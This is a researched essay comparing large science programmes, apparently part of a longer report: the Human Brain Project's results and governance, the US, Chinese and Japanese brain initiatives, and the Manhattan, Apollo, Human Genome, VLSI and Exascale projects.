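The leaders could also point to their proposal, which promised an "integrated ICT infrastructure" for brain research, and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project did build the infrastructure, but the public and the politicians had mostly heard about the simulated brain, which Markram had promoted heavily. Defenders of Japan's Fifth Generation project similarly pointed to its research aims after the products failed to appear.

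### What the project produced

The European Commission's panel counted more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries, who produced over 3,000 publications, including 2,250 journal articles. The panel described the €607 million as EU funding, but Naddaf reported that only €406 million of it came from the EU. If she is right, other funders paid about a third of the cost and the panel credited their money to the EU.

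The total works out to about €270,000 per journal article. The figure is hard to compare with the cost of ordinary grants because the project also paid for computers, software and data that other scientists now use.

The Multilevel Human Brain Atlas is probably the project's most useful scientific result. Researchers at Jülich in Germany cut donated brains into sections a fiftieth of a millimetre thick, stained the cells, scanned the sections and reassembled them on a computer. Because brains differ, they combined several into more than 200 maps that give the probability of finding a given area at a given place. Other scientists can attach data on genes, nerve fibres or brain activity to the same coordinates. The project's researchers used the atlas to identify six new areas in the front of the brain. The Jülich team had published its most detailed single brain, BigBrain, a few months before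 the project began, so some of this work would have gone ahead without the project.

The Human Brain Project supported two neuromorphic computers, machines whose circuits work somewhat like networks of nerve cells. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, uses a great many simple digital processors and runs at the speed of a living brain. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons and runs about 10,000 times faster, so it can reproduce a day of activity in under nine seconds. Earlier grants had paid for the original hardware of both. The project wrote much of the software that opened them to outside users and helped to fund their successors. A company in Dresden now sells machines that use the second-generation SpiNNaker chip.

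Some patients with drug-resistant epilepsy can have surgery to remove the tissue where their seizures start, if doctors can find it. To help locate it, Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille builds a model of each patient's brain. Brain scans show how the regions are connected, and each region gets a set of equations that can produce a seizure. A statistical program then adjusts the equations until the model reproduces the seizures that electrodes have recorded in the patient's brain. The adjusted equations show which regions are the likely source.

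The model treats each region as a single unit, so it does not need data on individual cells. The project's best prospect of helping patients therefore came from a much simpler kind of simulation than Markram had promised.

In its last years the project combined its data and software in an online platform called EBRAINS, which offers about 160 tools, over 1,000 datasets and access to supercomputers. By September 2023 it had 8,475 users from roughly 1,500 institutions. The panel called them "returning users" in its summary, but later in the report warned that the figures did not distinguish people who had logged in only once. In 2024 the brain atlas had about 1,500 different users a month, which is respectable for a specialist tool.

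### The funder's verdict and the scientists'

The Commission's panel concluded that the project had significantly advanced the understanding of the brain and created a new field of "digital neuroscience". The directorate that had created and funded the project appointed the panel's five members, who came from universities and industry and had all taken part in the Commission's earlier reviews of it. The three interviewees the panel named as examples, Katrin Amunts, Jan Bjaalie and Steve Furber, were all senior figures in the project. People who have approved a project's progress for years are likely to judge the result favourably, though the panel's conclusions may still be right.

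The panel also gave too much weight to some of the numbers in the assessment. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance indicators, but it had chosen the indicators itself. The nine included the number of institutions using EBRAINS and the number contributing data to it, and none of the results the panel reported for the nine concerned simulating a human brain.

The panel's patent figures are unreliable. It counted 92 patent filings, of which 12 had succeeded and about 35 were awaiting a decision. The project presumably abandoned or lost the other 45. The 12 successes cover nine inventions, because the panel counted some inventions once for each country or region. One of the 12 has the code that the European Patent Office gives to published applications, not granted patents. Another, for a way of detecting consciousness in coma patients, has a US number from June 2013, four months before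 the project started.

The same five experts were much more critical in their detailed chapters than in their summary. They found no major breakthroughs in the early work on cognition, and thought several later studies had no clear connection with the project's aims. They described the research on brain-inspired AI as fragmented. Hospitals had made only limited use of a platform for sharing medical data, one of the project's six original platforms. The experts also concluded that scientists were still at an early stage in connecting the brain's smallest structures with behaviour, which the simulation was supposed to do.

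Scientists had told Naddaf much the same a year earlier. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who had left after signing the letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none. David Hansel, who was not a member, thought the project had never drawn up a list of reasonable questions. But John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative, called EBRAINS a valuable tool and defended gathering data without a single grand hypothesis. O'Leary thought the new communities of scientists would last.

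The two reviews agree on most of the facts, including that the project failed at its headline goal and left substantial spillovers. They differ mainly in emphasis, because the panel judged the project largely by the aims the project adopted after 2015, while many of the scientists remembered the earlier ones. Neither review could show what European neuroscientists would have done with €607 million in ordinary grants, and several of the best results grew out of work that had started before 2013.

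### The epilepsy trial and EBRAINS since 2023

In June 2019, Jirsa's group began EPINOV, a clinical trial of its epilepsy model, with 356 patients at French hospitals. Doctors treating one randomly chosen group see a report from the patient's virtual brain before they decide on surgery. The researchers will compare how often patients in the two groups have seizures a year after the operation, according to the group's Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes.

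In July 2024 the Commission's panel expected the trial to produce results within months, but it had produced none by December 2025. That month EBRAINS, the platform's own organisation, gave an update in *EPINOV Clinical Trial*. The update described two individual cases, and in one of them the model suggested that surgeons could have removed less tissue. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to finish in late 2026, with the analysis to follow. The company turning the model into a product must test its commercial version separately before hospitals can use it.

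An earlier study of past patients was encouraging. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reported that, among patients who still had seizures after surgery, surgeons had left in place about 41 percent of the regions the model identified as causing seizures. The share was smaller among patients whose seizures had stopped. So the model may find tissue that surgeons miss, but only the trial can show whether using it helps patients. About 40 percent of patients who have this surgery still have seizures, so even a modest improvement would matter.

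EBRAINS still has no secure income. In March 2023 the Commission rejected its application for €38 million, then reopened the competition and awarded the money, starting in January 2024. The grant supports EBRAINS and partners at 59 institutions until the end of 2026. It is worth about €13 million a year, whereas the Human Brain Project averaged about €60 million.

The EU offered a further €32 million in March 2026. The European Research Executive Agency's *RIs services to support health research, accelerate the green transition* scheduled the result for October and the contract signing for February 2027. The winner must add AI tools to the platform and use its data to build AI models for neuroscience, according to CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health*. The Commission thus still sees the platform partly as industrial policy.

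In the longer term, EBRAINS wants to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, the legal form that the founders of the European Future AI Initiative have also chosen. It has a €1.4 million grant to work out the rules and finances by November 2027. For now it depends on fees from its national members and on one EU project after another, and its normal operating phase is not due to begin until 2029, according to CORDIS. A megaproject's budget pays for building infrastructure, and when the Human Brain Project ended, nobody had settled who would pay to keep its infrastructure running.

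### Which safeguards worked

Each step in the capture of the Human Brain Project was ordinary. A funder wanted a bold promise and chose the applicant who made it. The applicant became the manager because he knew the plan best. As manager, he funded the work in the plan, much of which was his own. People who doubted the plan then lost their funding or left, so those who remained agreed with him more.

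People who win ordinary research grants also spend the money on their own work, but this is not considered capture because they do not decide what a hundred other institutions receive, and different people judge their next application. ICOT in Tokyo had part of the same problem as the Human Brain Project, since the men who had chosen logic programming also chaired the committees that set its policy. The European project's leaders controlled a much larger network of outside scientists who depended on them for money.

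The safeguard that worked was a protest by scientists, which nobody had designed into the project. Most of those who signed the letter had other sources of income, so they could risk offending the project's leaders. The research was public, so they knew what the leaders had cut. Their threat of a boycott was effective because the Commission had presented the project as a Europe-wide collaboration and was about to have to approve the second phase of funding. A mediation committee with members from both sides then turned their complaints into specific changes.

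The Commission's own checks came too late. Theil found that the Commission mentioned management problems only after the letter, and its review, by another secret panel, appeared days before the mediators' report. The Commission could have prevented much of the trouble by imposing some simple rules before the first payment, such as requiring board members to leave the room when the board discussed their own projects and keeping managers off the committees that advised them.

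Even so, the reforms came fairly early, about a year and a half into a ten-year project. They could redirect most of the money but could not give the project a better goal, because the jury had chosen the goal in 2013 and the Commission had announced it publicly.

The competition's other winner, the Graphene Flagship, suggests that the goal mattered as well as the rules. It got a similar budget from the same Commission to develop uses for graphene, a very thin and strong form of carbon, but had no comparable revolt. Theil says this was because its leaders only loosely coordinated an open network and were doing engineering with a known material. One comparison cannot show which reason mattered more, but a small group would have found it harder to dominate a project in which companies could test each result for themselves.

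A board of 22 is harder for one person to control than a committee of three, but its members also have many projects to protect and less reason to close any of them. This may partly explain Frégnac's "bits of the brain". Neuroscience was fragmented long before 2015, so the reforms weren't the only cause. But they removed the people who had held the project to a single aim, and the new board didn't bring the pieces together in EBRAINS until the project's last three years.

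## Whether spreading the money works better: the US, Chinese and Japanese brain programmes

The US BRAIN Initiative began in the same year as the Human Brain Project, but its sponsors never promised to simulate a brain. Its main sponsor, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), divided the money among many competing teams. Scientists in the programme have since catalogued the cell types of the mouse and human brain, traced the complete wiring of a fly's brain, and mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in fine detail. These results are the best evidence so far for a distributed programme. But large, closely managed groups produced all three, and the programme's budget has fallen by more than a third since 2023.

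### Tools before theory

In 2013 NIH asked a group of neuroscientists, led by Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford, to plan its share of the programme. Scientists would spend five years mainly building tools, then five years using them to find out how brain circuits work. The group's report, *BRAIN 2025* (2014), proposed spending about $4.5 billion over those ten years, starting in 2016. Congress gave NIH about $4.3 billion.

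The planners had a good reason to start with tools. Neuroscientists disagreed about how circuits produce thought, and any theory the planners had picked in 2014 might have been wrong. A better microscope is useful whichever theory turns out to be right. Japan's Fifth Generation machines, by contrast, were of little use to anyone who didn't want logic programming. The drawback of starting with tools is that "better tools" is a vague goal, and almost any programme of this size would achieve it to some extent.

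Ten NIH institutes manage the programme, while the National Science Foundation and several defence and intelligence agencies run their own parts of it. Outside scientists score each application to NIH, whose staff then choose among the high-scoring ones. Grants usually last three to five years. Members of the planning group could apply like anyone else, but unlike the leaders of the Human Brain Project, they did not divide up the money.

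### The cell atlases of 2023

Nearly all the cells in a brain carry the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones. A laboratory can separate the cells, read which genes each one is using, and use a computer to group similar cells. A second method shows where each group sits in a slice of brain. In 2017 NIH set up a network of laboratories to do this for whole brains, at a cost of about $250 million over five years.

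Zizhen Yao and colleagues published the mouse atlas in Nature in December 2023. They measured about 7 million cells, kept the 4 million that passed their quality checks, and located another 4.3 million in brain slices. They sorted the cells by computer into 5,322 clusters within 34 broad classes. Two months earlier in Science, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues had sorted more than 3 million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the human brain into 461 clusters.

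The count of 5,322 clusters in the mouse brain depends partly on how different two groups of cells must be before the software separates them. The human brains came from only three donors, which is too few to show how people differ. The atlases also list types of cell without explaining what most of them do. They are useful because researchers can look up which genes distinguish one type, then design a way to switch on just those cells.

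### The fly connectome of 2024

A connectome shows which nerve cells connect to which. In October 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a paper in Nature with a connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The only earlier complete maps were of much smaller nervous systems, such as that of a worm with 302 neurons.

The work took three main steps:

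1. Scientists at Janelia, a private research campus in Virginia, cut one fly's brain into about 7,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes.
2. A Princeton team used neural networks to follow each cell from slice to slice.
3. The software sometimes joined two cells or cut one in half, so scientists, paid tracers and volunteers corrected it through a shared website called FlyWire.

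The corrections took an estimated 33 person-years. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, that is only $3.3 million, excluding the microscopes and years of software development. The BRAIN Initiative paid for much of the tracing, but the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which runs Janelia, paid for the images, and British funders supported much of the cell-type labelling.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simulation of the fly's brain, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the model predicted which other cells would help to start feeding. Experiments on real flies agreed with about nine in ten of the predictions. This was roughly the sort of whole-brain simulation that Henry Markram had wanted, although of a fly and with far simpler cells. It worked because others had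 first measured the kind of wiring that Markram's team had to estimate. The simulation cannot learn, and Shiu's team tested it only on feeding and grooming.

### MICrONS and the attempt to improve AI

In 2016 the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a five-year programme of about $100 million with a more ambitious goal. Its managers wanted to find out how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, processes information, and to use the answer to make machine learning more like human learning. At the time, machines needed thousands of examples to learn to recognise an object, where a child could learn from a few.

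IARPA hired three teams with different methods, and one of them produced the map that Nature published in April 2025. Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine showed films to a mouse whose neurons glowed when active, and recorded the activity of about 75,000 of these neurons. The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed them. Princeton's software traced more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Scientists could then compare what a cell responded to with which cells it was connected to, on a larger scale than ever before.

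Researchers using the wiring map found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, even after allowing for how close their branches came. Placing synapses wherever branches pass close together, as Markram's Blue Brain team did, would miss part of this pattern. Other researchers found that inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, connect selectively. But the map comes from one mouse, and by 2025 people had corrected the full wiring of only a small fraction of its neurons.

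MICrONS did little for machine learning. In 2019 the Baylor team trained an image-recognition network to represent pictures partly as a mouse's visual cortex does, and the network became harder to fool with noise or doctored images. The experiment was small, and AI companies did not build their products on it. Language models learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples during the same years, mainly through larger networks and more data. MICrONS itself benefited more from machine learning, since nobody could have traced half a billion synapses without neural networks. The programme missed its main goal but did a lot for neuroscience, including for the fly researchers, who used tracing software that the Princeton team had developed for the mouse.

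### The budget since 2014

NIH funds the BRAIN Initiative partly from the ordinary budgets of the ten institutes, called "base" funding, and partly from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress set an amount in advance for each year from 2017 to 2026.

| US budget year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 46 | – | 46 |
| 2015 | 85 | – | 85 |
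| 2016 | 150 | – | 150 |
| 2017 | 250 | 10 | 260 |
| 2018 | 314 | 86 | 400 |
| 2019 | 314 | 115 | 429 |
| 2020 | 360 | 140 | 500 |
| 2021 | 460 | 100 | 560 |
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027 | Undecided | 0 | Undecided |

In 2023, when the BRAIN Initiative's total funding was at its highest, Congress replaced permanent money with temporary money. *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, published by the NIH BRAIN Initiative, explains that Cures Act money rose by $298 million that year and that Congress took the opportunity to cut base funding by $238 million. The loss became visible only in 2024, when the Cures Act money fell on schedule and Congress did not restore the base. If base funding had stayed at $468 million, the programme would have had $640 million that year instead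 of $402 million.

In 2026 the total rose to $429 million, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Nearly all the increase was scheduled Cures Act money. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, warned that NIH might still award fewer grants because it was paying more of them in full upfront. With $50 million to spend on new five-year grants worth $1 million a year, an agency can start 50 if it pays year by year, but only ten if it pays the whole cost at once.

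Congress has not yet replaced the Cures Act money, which ended with the 2026 budget year. In the spring, 150 organisations asked for $468 million in base funding, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. The House bill for 2027 contains no direct Cures Act funding, as the House Appropriations Committee Democrats noted in their summary. The bill would give the neurology institute, one of the ten, an extra $62 million and the mental health institute no increase, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Even if all $62 million went to the BRAIN Initiative, it would replace less than a third of the missing $195 million.

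The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that funding levels were still unsettled and that the government's temporary funding would expire on 11 December. If Congress leaves base funding at $234 million, the US programme will have about a third of what it had in 2023.

### Whether a single goal would have protected it

It seems plausible that Congress found the BRAIN Initiative easy to cut because it had no single goal. When a distributed programme like this is cut, NIH awards fewer grants. Voters don't see a half-built machine, and nobody knows which discoveries the lost grants would have produced.

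The budget record gives this idea little support. Congress set the Cures Act amounts in 2016, long before it could judge the results. The same law funded precision medicine, which aims to fit treatment to each patient's genes and way of life. Its main programme, All of Us, has an easily checked goal of recruiting at least a million volunteers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) put the combined cut to brain research and precision medicine at $280 million in 2025. The BRAIN Initiative lost $81 million of that, and precision medicine lost $199 million, more than twice as much.

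A single goal does not protect a project from cancellation either. Congress stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it. The Human Brain Project kept its funding for the full ten years, but its successor platform now gets about a fifth as much per year. A multi-year commitment probably protected the European project more than its goal did. The BRAIN Initiative had such a commitment for only part of its budget, and Congress could cut the rest each year.

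The timing of a cut matters as much as its size. Suppose an agency with a budget of $680 million has promised $400 million of the following year's money to existing grants. If its budget falls to $402 million that year, it has $2 million left for new grants. It can trim existing grants a little, but new projects lose the most funding, whether or not they are better than the old ones.

### The China Brain Project

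Chinese scientists describe their programme as "one body, two wings". The body is the study of how the brain produces cognition, and the wings are research on brain disorders and brain-inspired computing. Yicai Global's *China's 'Brain Project' to Be Unveiled by Year-End* reported an early promise to match the American programme's spending.

China's brain project did not come close to matching the US budget. Normile (2022), in *China's big brain project is finally gathering steam*, put its funding at 5 billion yuan ($746 million) under the 2021 to 2025 five-year plan. NIH's BRAIN budget for the same years was about $2.6 billion. Money buys more research in China because salaries are lower, but probably not enough to close the gap. The Hong Kong journalist Stephen Chen gave a figure 20 times as high, 100 billion yuan, in *Rare public row erupts over funding for US$16 billion China Brain Project*.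 The lower figure is more believable for the first five years, because the science ministry's first call for proposals in 2021 offered only a little over 3.1 billion yuan. The wide difference between two respected publications shows how little the government has disclosed.

The project's governance looks more like the early Human Brain Project than the BRAIN Initiative. A committee under Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist in Shanghai, chose 11 centres and about 50 smaller groups, according to the Science report reproduced in the University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)* (2022). Rao Yi, a member of the expert committee, publicly complained of conflicts of interest. He told Chen that too few institutes were getting the money and that unqualified people were leading teams, and he wanted to postpone the project. The chief scientist replied that resources would inevitably concentrate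 in the areas that mattered most to society.

Rao had a stake in the matter too. He had helped to found a brain institute in Beijing that needed 400 million yuan a year at full size, and its leaders hoped to get much of that from the national project, according to Scientific American's *Beijing Launches Pioneering Brain Science Center*. His complaint resembles the European scientists' letter of 2014, but there is no sign that a public mediation followed, as it did in Europe. Without the committee's records, an outsider cannot tell whether the committee favoured its own members or chose the strongest laboratories, many of which were bound to be represented on it.

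The best-documented results are maps. In 2023 a team that included Poo and the gene-sequencing company BGI published in Cell an atlas of the macaque cortex, with 264 cell types from 143 regions. China has an advantage because it allows and pays for monkey research on a scale that Western countries no longer match. It now leads an international collaboration to map primate brains, according to Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains*. One method the collaboration may use can read the active genes of nearly a million cells on a single chip. Andrew Parker, a member of the collaboration, told Science that preserved human tissue "will never be as good" as animal tissue for anatomy.

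Evidence on the project's computing work is weaker. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas and Chang, 2020) treated brain-inspired AI, connectomes and brain-computer interfaces as one field of Chinese research, but it appeared a year before the project formally began. Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip, which can run both ordinary neural networks and more brain-like ones, appeared in 2019, also before the project began. China's leading language models use much the same methods as American ones and show no obvious influence from the brain project.

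### Japan's Brain/MINDS

Japan's science ministry started Brain/MINDS in 2014 and passed it to a new medical research agency the following year. The planned budget was about ¥40 billion over ten years, less than $400 million at the time. Its scientists planned to map the brain of the marmoset, a small monkey that breeds quickly, lives in family groups and has a frontal cortex that resembles a human's more closely than a mouse's does. They then hoped to use genetically modified marmosets to study human psychiatric and neurological disorders.

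Japan's programme was only partly centralised. RIKEN, a large national research institute, did much of the mapping with Keio University, while other groups won funding through open calls. The programme produced an atlas of where genes are active in the marmoset brain, brain scans of 216 living marmosets, and a map of the connections from the front of the cortex to other regions. Researchers elsewhere can download all of these.

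The mapping half of the goal went fairly well. The medical half is much less certain, since no treatment from the programme is in ordinary use, though ten years is a short time to develop one. In 2024 the agency began a successor, Brain/MINDS 2.0, with more emphasis on disease and computer models of the brain. Little public evidence shows how often foreign laboratories use the marmoset data, or what Japanese neuroscientists would otherwise have done with the money. We can therefore list the results of both Asian programmes but not say whether they were worth the cost.

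### Comparison with the European project

The Human Brain Project cost €607 million. Counted generously, it produced five lasting resources: the brain atlas, the EBRAINS platform, two brain-like computers and the epilepsy model. That works out to about €120 million each. The American cell atlases cost about $250 million and MICrONS about $100 million, so by this crude measure neither the European nor the American work was clearly cheaper per resource.

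Even this comparison is biased towards the United States, because it picks out the American successes and ignores the rest of the spending. NIH had spent about $4.5 billion by 2025. To match the European project's output per dollar, it would need more than 30 resources as useful as the five European ones. It may have them, since BRAIN grants also paid for many smaller tools, such as proteins that light up when a neuron fires, but nobody seems to have counted them. NIH also spent more than five times as much per year as the European project, so better American results don't prove that the American way of dividing the money was better.

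The American programme was easier for outsiders to join. Any qualified team could apply, whereas the Human Brain Project's leaders controlled most of its money until the reforms of 2015. The MICrONS data were also open to the public from 2021, almost four years before the main papers appeared. Short deadlines now weaken this openness somewhat, because they favour people who already work together and have a plan ready. In August 2026 NIH invited teams of three to six investigators to apply for about $1 million a year and gave them 38 days, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee wants agencies to allow at least 60 days for most grants.

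The clearest American advantage was in ending weak projects. An NIH grant runs out after a few years and its holder has to compete again, so the agency can drop a line of work without anyone admitting failure. Changing the Human Brain Project's course took an open letter, a mediation and the removal of its leaders. American reviewers did not always choose well, and they may keep renewing a fashionable method, but a bad choice by one panel did not commit the whole programme to it.

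### The case for more central control

Defenders of central programmes say that scattered grants lead laboratories to repeat one another's work, store their data in incompatible formats, and avoid anything too large for one team. The three main American results partly support this view, because NIH did not get them by awarding small grants without coordinating the work. The cell atlas succeeded because a few large centres, especially the Allen Institute, processed cells in the same way. The MICrONS team had a manager at IARPA, a shared specimen and a strict division of labour.

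The United States could also rely on large laboratories that the BRAIN Initiative had not built. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for the Allen Institute, and the Hughes fortune paid for Janelia. A country without such laboratories might need to build a central one before it could run a distributed programme.

Duplication did less harm than the critics suggest, and sometimes helped. Before the whole-brain map, Janelia had published a connectome of about half of another fly's brain. Philipp Schlegel and colleagues compared the two maps and could not reliably find about a third of the cell types from the first in the second. A central project that mapped only one fly might have reported those types as common to the species.

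The objection about large instruments is stronger. A mouse brain is roughly 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample. At the same cost per cubic millimetre, mapping it would take about $50 billion, so methods must become far cheaper first. Even then, the job would need many microscopes working to one standard for years. In 2023 NIH divided $150 million among 11 projects to develop the methods. Spreading the money makes sense while nobody knows which method will be cheapest. Once that is clear, a single facility would probably do the mapping better, but NIH would struggle to promise it ten years of funding because Congress sets NIH's budget every year.

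## What the programmes that met their targets had in common

Most of the computing and brain programmes missed their headline goals, but other large government programmes did what their sponsors promised. The table lists five of them: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, Japan's VLSI chip project, and the US Exascale Computing Project, which prepared software for a new class of supercomputer.

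| Programme | Goal | Cost at the time | Years | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb in time for use in the war | About $2 billion | 1942–1945 | US Army, with universities and industrial contractors | A test in July 1945 and two bombs dropped on Japan in August |
| Apollo | A person on the Moon and safely back before 1970 | $25.8 billion | 1961–1972 | NASA, with industrial contractors | First landing in July 1969, six in all |
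| Human Genome Project | The DNA sequence of humans and several other species by 2005 | About $3 billion | 1990–2003 | US health and energy agencies, with partners in five other countries | 92 percent of the human sequence, two years early |
| VLSI project | The techniques for making the next generation of chips | ¥70 billion, including ¥30 billion in public loans | 1976–1980 | Five rival manufacturers, under Japan's trade ministry | Working techniques, and a strong position in memory chips |
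| Exascale Computing Project | Software for computers that do a billion billion calculations a second | $1.8 billion, excluding the computers | 2016–2024 | Six US Energy Department laboratories | Most software targets met; the first such computer, Frontier, ran in 2022 |

### The atomic bomb

The physics came first. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. The fragments weighed less than the original atom because some of its mass had become energy. Splitting also released more neutrons, which might split more atoms in a chain reaction.

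*The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), describes how quickly the science behind the bomb advanced. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up only one part in 140 of natural uranium. In 1941 Glenn Seaborg's team in California identified plutonium, which a reactor could make from the common kind of uranium. That summer a British committee calculated that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The estimates were rough, though, and an American committee put the figure between 2 and 100 kilograms.

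Before the heavy spending began, scientists knew which process would release the energy and which materials might work, but not how to produce more than traces of those materials. In May 1942 they were considering four methods. Three separated uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, by forcing a gas through porous barriers, spinning it in centrifuges, or bending a beam of atoms with magnets. The fourth was to make plutonium in a reactor. The committee in charge could not tell which was best and recommended pursuing them all.

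Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over in September, dropped the centrifuges in November because their parts kept failing. On 1 December he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The first self-sustaining chain reaction took place in Chicago the next day.

Groves saved time by going straight from the laboratory to full-sized plants, but this led to breakdowns. The magnets in the first separation plant short-circuited, and in mid-1944 the gas plant still had no adequate barriers. That year he added thermal diffusion, a method an earlier committee had rejected. The engineers eventually used the three uranium methods together, feeding partly enriched material from one plant into another. The gas plant cost $512 million, the magnet plant $478 million and the plutonium works $390 million, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan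 Project*. The gas and magnet plants together took about half of the project's money.

The bomb designers also needed an alternative. In July 1944 they found that reactor-made plutonium would react too early in a gun design, which fires one piece into another. They switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Implosion seemed unlikely to work at the time, but it succeeded in the test a year later. The designers kept the simpler gun design for uranium and were confident enough to use it without a full test.

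By then the original reason for the project, the fear of a German bomb, was disappearing, but the technical goal stayed the same. In August 1944 Groves and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, recognised that Germany might surrender before a bomb was ready, which would make Japan the probable target. In a memo of April 1945, quoted in IEER's *Always the Target*, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". That may describe his own planning, but it is not why the project began. Germany surrendered two weeks later, and the work continued at full speed. Within a month a government committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning.

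### Apollo and the genome

NASA had been studying a crewed Moon landing since 1959, so it could answer quickly when President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union there. Large rockets were already flying, and the laws of motion had been known for centuries. The hard part was making much bigger and more reliable machines, which NASA specified and private contractors mostly built.

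Kennedy told Congress that Apollo would take many years and cost a great deal, and that if the country was unwilling to pay, it should decide so at once. Funding rose tenfold in the first few years, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. It peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and then fell steeply. The society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* attributes part of Apollo's success to having money when it was needed. The society campaigns for space exploration and so has an interest in this lesson, but the explanation makes sense, since engineers have to solve the hard problems before the first flight.

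When the Human Genome Project started, chemists could already read the order of the four "letters" in a piece of DNA, but their method was too slow for the project. Its scientists spent years improving the method and practised on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and worms. Twenty universities and research centres in six countries took part, and a few large ones did much of the work. They agreed to release their data quickly so that other scientists could use it before the project ended.

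Human Genome Project scientists announced an essentially complete sequence in April 2003. It covered 92 percent of the genome and had almost 400 gaps, which another group did not fill until 2022, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US genome institute, NHGRI. The scientists had gone as far as their method allowed, and most biologists could use the sequence without the missing parts.

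The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* says that human sequencing was only a small fraction of the cost, and that the rest paid for work on diseases, other species, new technology, computing and ethics. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* cites an estimate that federal investment of $5.4 billion generated nearly $1 trillion of economic output by 2012, a return of 178 to 1. That estimate greatly overstates the project's value, because it measures output rather than benefit and some of the genomics industry would have grown up anyway.

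### Japan's chip project

The VLSI project took its name from "very large scale integration", the practice of putting a great many circuits on one chip. Japanese politicians feared that IBM would soon launch a "future system" built with such chips. IBM had abandoned its project of that name in 1975, so the Japanese effort, like the Manhattan Project, began as an attempt to beat a rival that was not seriously competing.

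The five manufacturers, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, joined reluctantly, to get the government loans. They argued for half a year about where to put the shared laboratory. For *From Imitation to Innovation*, Sakakibara (1983) interviewed the people involved and found that the laboratory worked well once it opened. Its manager, the government engineer Yasuo Tarui, chose about 100 researchers himself and asked the companies to lend them. The researchers worked on tools and materials that every chip maker needed, while the companies developed applications in separate laboratories.

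By 1980 the project's researchers could use electron beams to draw lines a thousandth of a millimetre wide or less. The project had produced more than 1,000 patent applications, 16 percent of them from people at different companies working together. Imported machines' share of Japan's market for chip-making equipment fell from 70–80 percent to about half. According to the Computer History Museum's *1978*, a later phase took Japan to a leading position in memory chips.

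It is harder to say how much of this the government caused. The companies provided more than half the money and already wanted to make these chips. The head of Texas Instruments said his company could afford such spending alone. The loans and the shared laboratory probably helped the Japanese firms make the chips sooner, and saved them from each solving the same problems.

### The exascale computers

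The American project was the most closely measured of the five. One target was for 11 scientific programs to perform at least 50 times better than at the start. The project's director, Diachin (2024), explains in its final report, *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, that outside experts took one to three months to check each result. Only about half of the programs had to meet the target for the project to pass, but ten of the 11 did. Suppliers also completed all 267 of their agreed milestones.

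The Frontier computer at Oak Ridge reached exascale speed, a billion billion calculations a second, in May 2022. The team finished a year early and $95 million under budget, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Uniting to build solutions* (2025). The Energy Department had expected a second computer, Aurora, to be the country's first exascale machine, in 2021, but it did not reach that speed until May 2024. Because the department had ordered machines with different chips, Aurora's delay did not stop Frontier.

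In *Exascale Computing Project* (2025), Kothe, who directed the project, calls its long, stable funding a "game-changer" but estimates that unnecessary procedures may have added 10 percent to the cost and time. People came to treat the project's 2016 statement of purpose as if it were "set in stone", which helped the staff finish on time but limited their response to AI. Although AI advanced rapidly during those years, the project spent less than 5 percent of its money on it, and Kothe needed six months to persuade the sponsors to begin.

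### Four possible conditions

All five programmes had **a measurable end point**, though the VLSI project's was fairly loose. This is partly because of how they were selected, since a programme can't be said to have met its target unless the target was clear. A clear target is not enough, however. DARPA's self-driving vehicle had exact targets for distance and speed but never came close to meeting them. ICOT's engineers in Tokyo reached their speed target, but few people turned out to need what it measured.

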